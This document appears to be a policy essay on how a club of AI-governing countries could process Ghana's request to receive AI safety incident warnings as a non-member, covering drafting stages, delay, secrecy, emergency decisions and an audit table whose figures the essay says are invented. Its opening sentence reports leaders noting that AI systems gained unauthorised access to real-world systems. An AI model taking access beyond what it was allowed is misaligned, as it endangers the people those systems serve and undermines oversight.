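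In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders noted that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. In November, governments and AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to share warnings about such incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Granting Ghana's request would settle whether a country outside the club gets these warnings, which a general pledge can leave open.

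The request could fail in the first month if the club had defined the revision as being about testing models before release. Staff might then reject a request about incidents as out of scope and never mention it again. To prevent this, the log has to include the requests that staff reject and their reasons.

At the regional meeting in month 3, Ghana's neighbours might prefer to ask for something else. Tanner and colleagues report that in the UN's consultations, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. African leaders also disagree about how much to stress the dangers. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September call. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister focused on the digital divide in that month's UN debate, and Nigeria, in its statement, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia".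 Ghana could argue that a warning about a hacked hospital is useful to a government enthusiastic about AI, since its hospitals will use more of it. If 11 of the 15 governments agree, two object and two do not answer, the seat-holder reports all three numbers.

Support from other regions is harder to predict. No Latin American leader was among the 22 when the September call appeared, and Argentina's president told the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI pre-emptively. A duty to warn after an incident might be easier to accept there than testing before release, but Ghana would have to make that case itself.

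In months 5 and 6, the most likely danger is that members will weaken Ghana's request. A member might propose that developers "are encouraged to share information with relevant partners, as appropriate". The club could present this as a response to Ghana because it still concerns incidents, but a developer could decide that Ghana was not a relevant partner and that sharing nothing was appropriate. Ghana's seat-holder needs to know beforehand that it can negotiate the 72-hour limit but not the words "whether or not that country belongs to the club", which are the point of the request.

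During the comment period, companies object that they often can't tell which countries an incident has affected, and don't know whom to call in 180 governments. The objection is fair, and a better version would have the developer warn its own government within 72 hours. That government would then have 48 hours to warn a contact that each affected country has named in advance. Ghana would wait up to five days for a warning, but the company would have to contact only one government.

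A clause in the first draft can still be deleted from the second. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, followed the UN negotiations that set up the Dialogue and the scientific panel. One revision added an independent committee to help oversee the choice of scientists and opened the Dialogue fully to groups other than governments. The organisation called the next revision "a clear regression". In the example, the month 9 log must include reasons for deletions as well as changes, and Ghana has month 10 to gather four seat-holders who will take a deleted clause to the plenary.

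One member can still stop the clause there. It might argue that its intelligence agencies sometimes need to keep an intrusion secret while they investigate. The members could then allow a time-limited delay for such investigations or drop the clause. If they drop it, the six seat-holders can add their footnote, and Ghana can raise the matter at the UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

If the clause passes, a club that already wanted incident reporting could not credit all of it to Ghana. For example, the leaders of Canada and Germany signed the September call. If those countries were members, only the extension to countries outside the club would count under the test for a claim of influence. Ghana's dated request from month 1 would be good evidence for that.

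The clause could also fail after adoption, because the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris declaration, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The clause also depends on Ghana, because nobody will read the warning if Ghana never names a contact, or names one who leaves the job in March.

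### Delay

Critics could object that a year is too long for a code about such a fast-changing technology. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in length or difficulty roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, length or difficulty would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 over twelve months. A test that seemed demanding when the club called for ideas might be trivial by the plenary.

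This is a good reason to keep test thresholds out of the slow process. The club could put them in a technical annex that members update every three months, after giving seat-holders two weeks to comment. The slow process better suits questions such as who should get a warning after an incident, because the answer does not change with each new model and Ghana's view is as useful as Japan's.

The regional stages also add less time than they seem to, because the regions can meet during the several months members would need anyway to consult their own ministries and companies. A club with only six months could hold all the regional meetings online and shorten the comment period. It should keep the early call for requests and the replies, which take little time and do the most to keep requests from being lost.

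### Leaks of sensitive material

A paper on frontier models might describe how to break into a power station, and no member would want to send that to 90 governments. Ghana's clause requires that the hospital be told that an intruder got in and which machines to disconnect, but it doesn't require anyone to share the method of attack.

If a text does need such detail, the club could publish the heading of each withheld passage with a one-line reason and a date for reviewing the decision. Seat-holders could read some passages in a secure room without taking copies. Members should accept the same restrictions, since they could also leak the text.

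This would not satisfy everybody, since a member might refuse, perhaps rightly, to show a passage to a seat-holder with close ties to a hostile intelligence service. In those cases non-members would have a say over the secrecy rules but not over the secret text. If members began withholding passages about prices or market access on security grounds, the published reasons would at least reveal the pattern.

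### Decisions within days

Some decisions cannot wait for a scheduled meeting. In June 2026, the US government imposed and lifted controls on two Anthropic models within 18 days. Even planned releases leave little time. A US executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to a new model for at most 30 days before release.

In an emergency, the club's chair could call the six seat-holders as well as the members, giving the seat-holders perhaps a few hours to comment. The members could then act immediately, but their decision would lapse after 60 days unless they renewed it following a written consultation. A temporary restriction that nobody has to renew could easily become permanent, so the time limit addresses a concern that Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, raised at the UN in September. Dar took calls to slow frontier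 AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

This procedure would have done little in June, because the American government acted alone. A club can require its members to consult before they act together. It can ask a member to warn the others before acting alone, but a government that thinks its security is at risk will probably act before warning them.

### A short audit

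After each revision, an organization outside the club, such as a university, could check the log. The results below are invented to show how the measures work.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Governments at the regional meetings | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Places filled by seat-holders at three drafting sessions | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Requests made before drafting began | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Requests answered with reasons before the plenary | 72 of 80 (90%) |
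| Requests adopted | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Requests adopted that no member had already sought | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The last row is a much better indicator of influence than the attendance (80 percent) and adoption (25 percent) rates a press officer would quote. It is also the hardest to measure, because members can claim afterwards that they had already wanted a change. Each member should therefore give the auditor a sealed list of its aims before the call for requests opens. A limit of ten aims would stop members from listing every change they might later want to take credit for.

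Even the last figure can mislead, because a constituency could raise it by asking for trivial changes, and a refusal may be correct. In this example, a club that accepted eight corrections to its definitions and rejected Ghana's clause would score better than one that accepted only Ghana's clause. The auditor should therefore read the eight adopted requests and ask non-members which refusals mattered most to them.

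A second check a year later would show whether anyone applies what the club adopted. For Ghana's clause, the auditor could list the known incidents that affected non-members, then ask each affected government when it got a warning and from whom.
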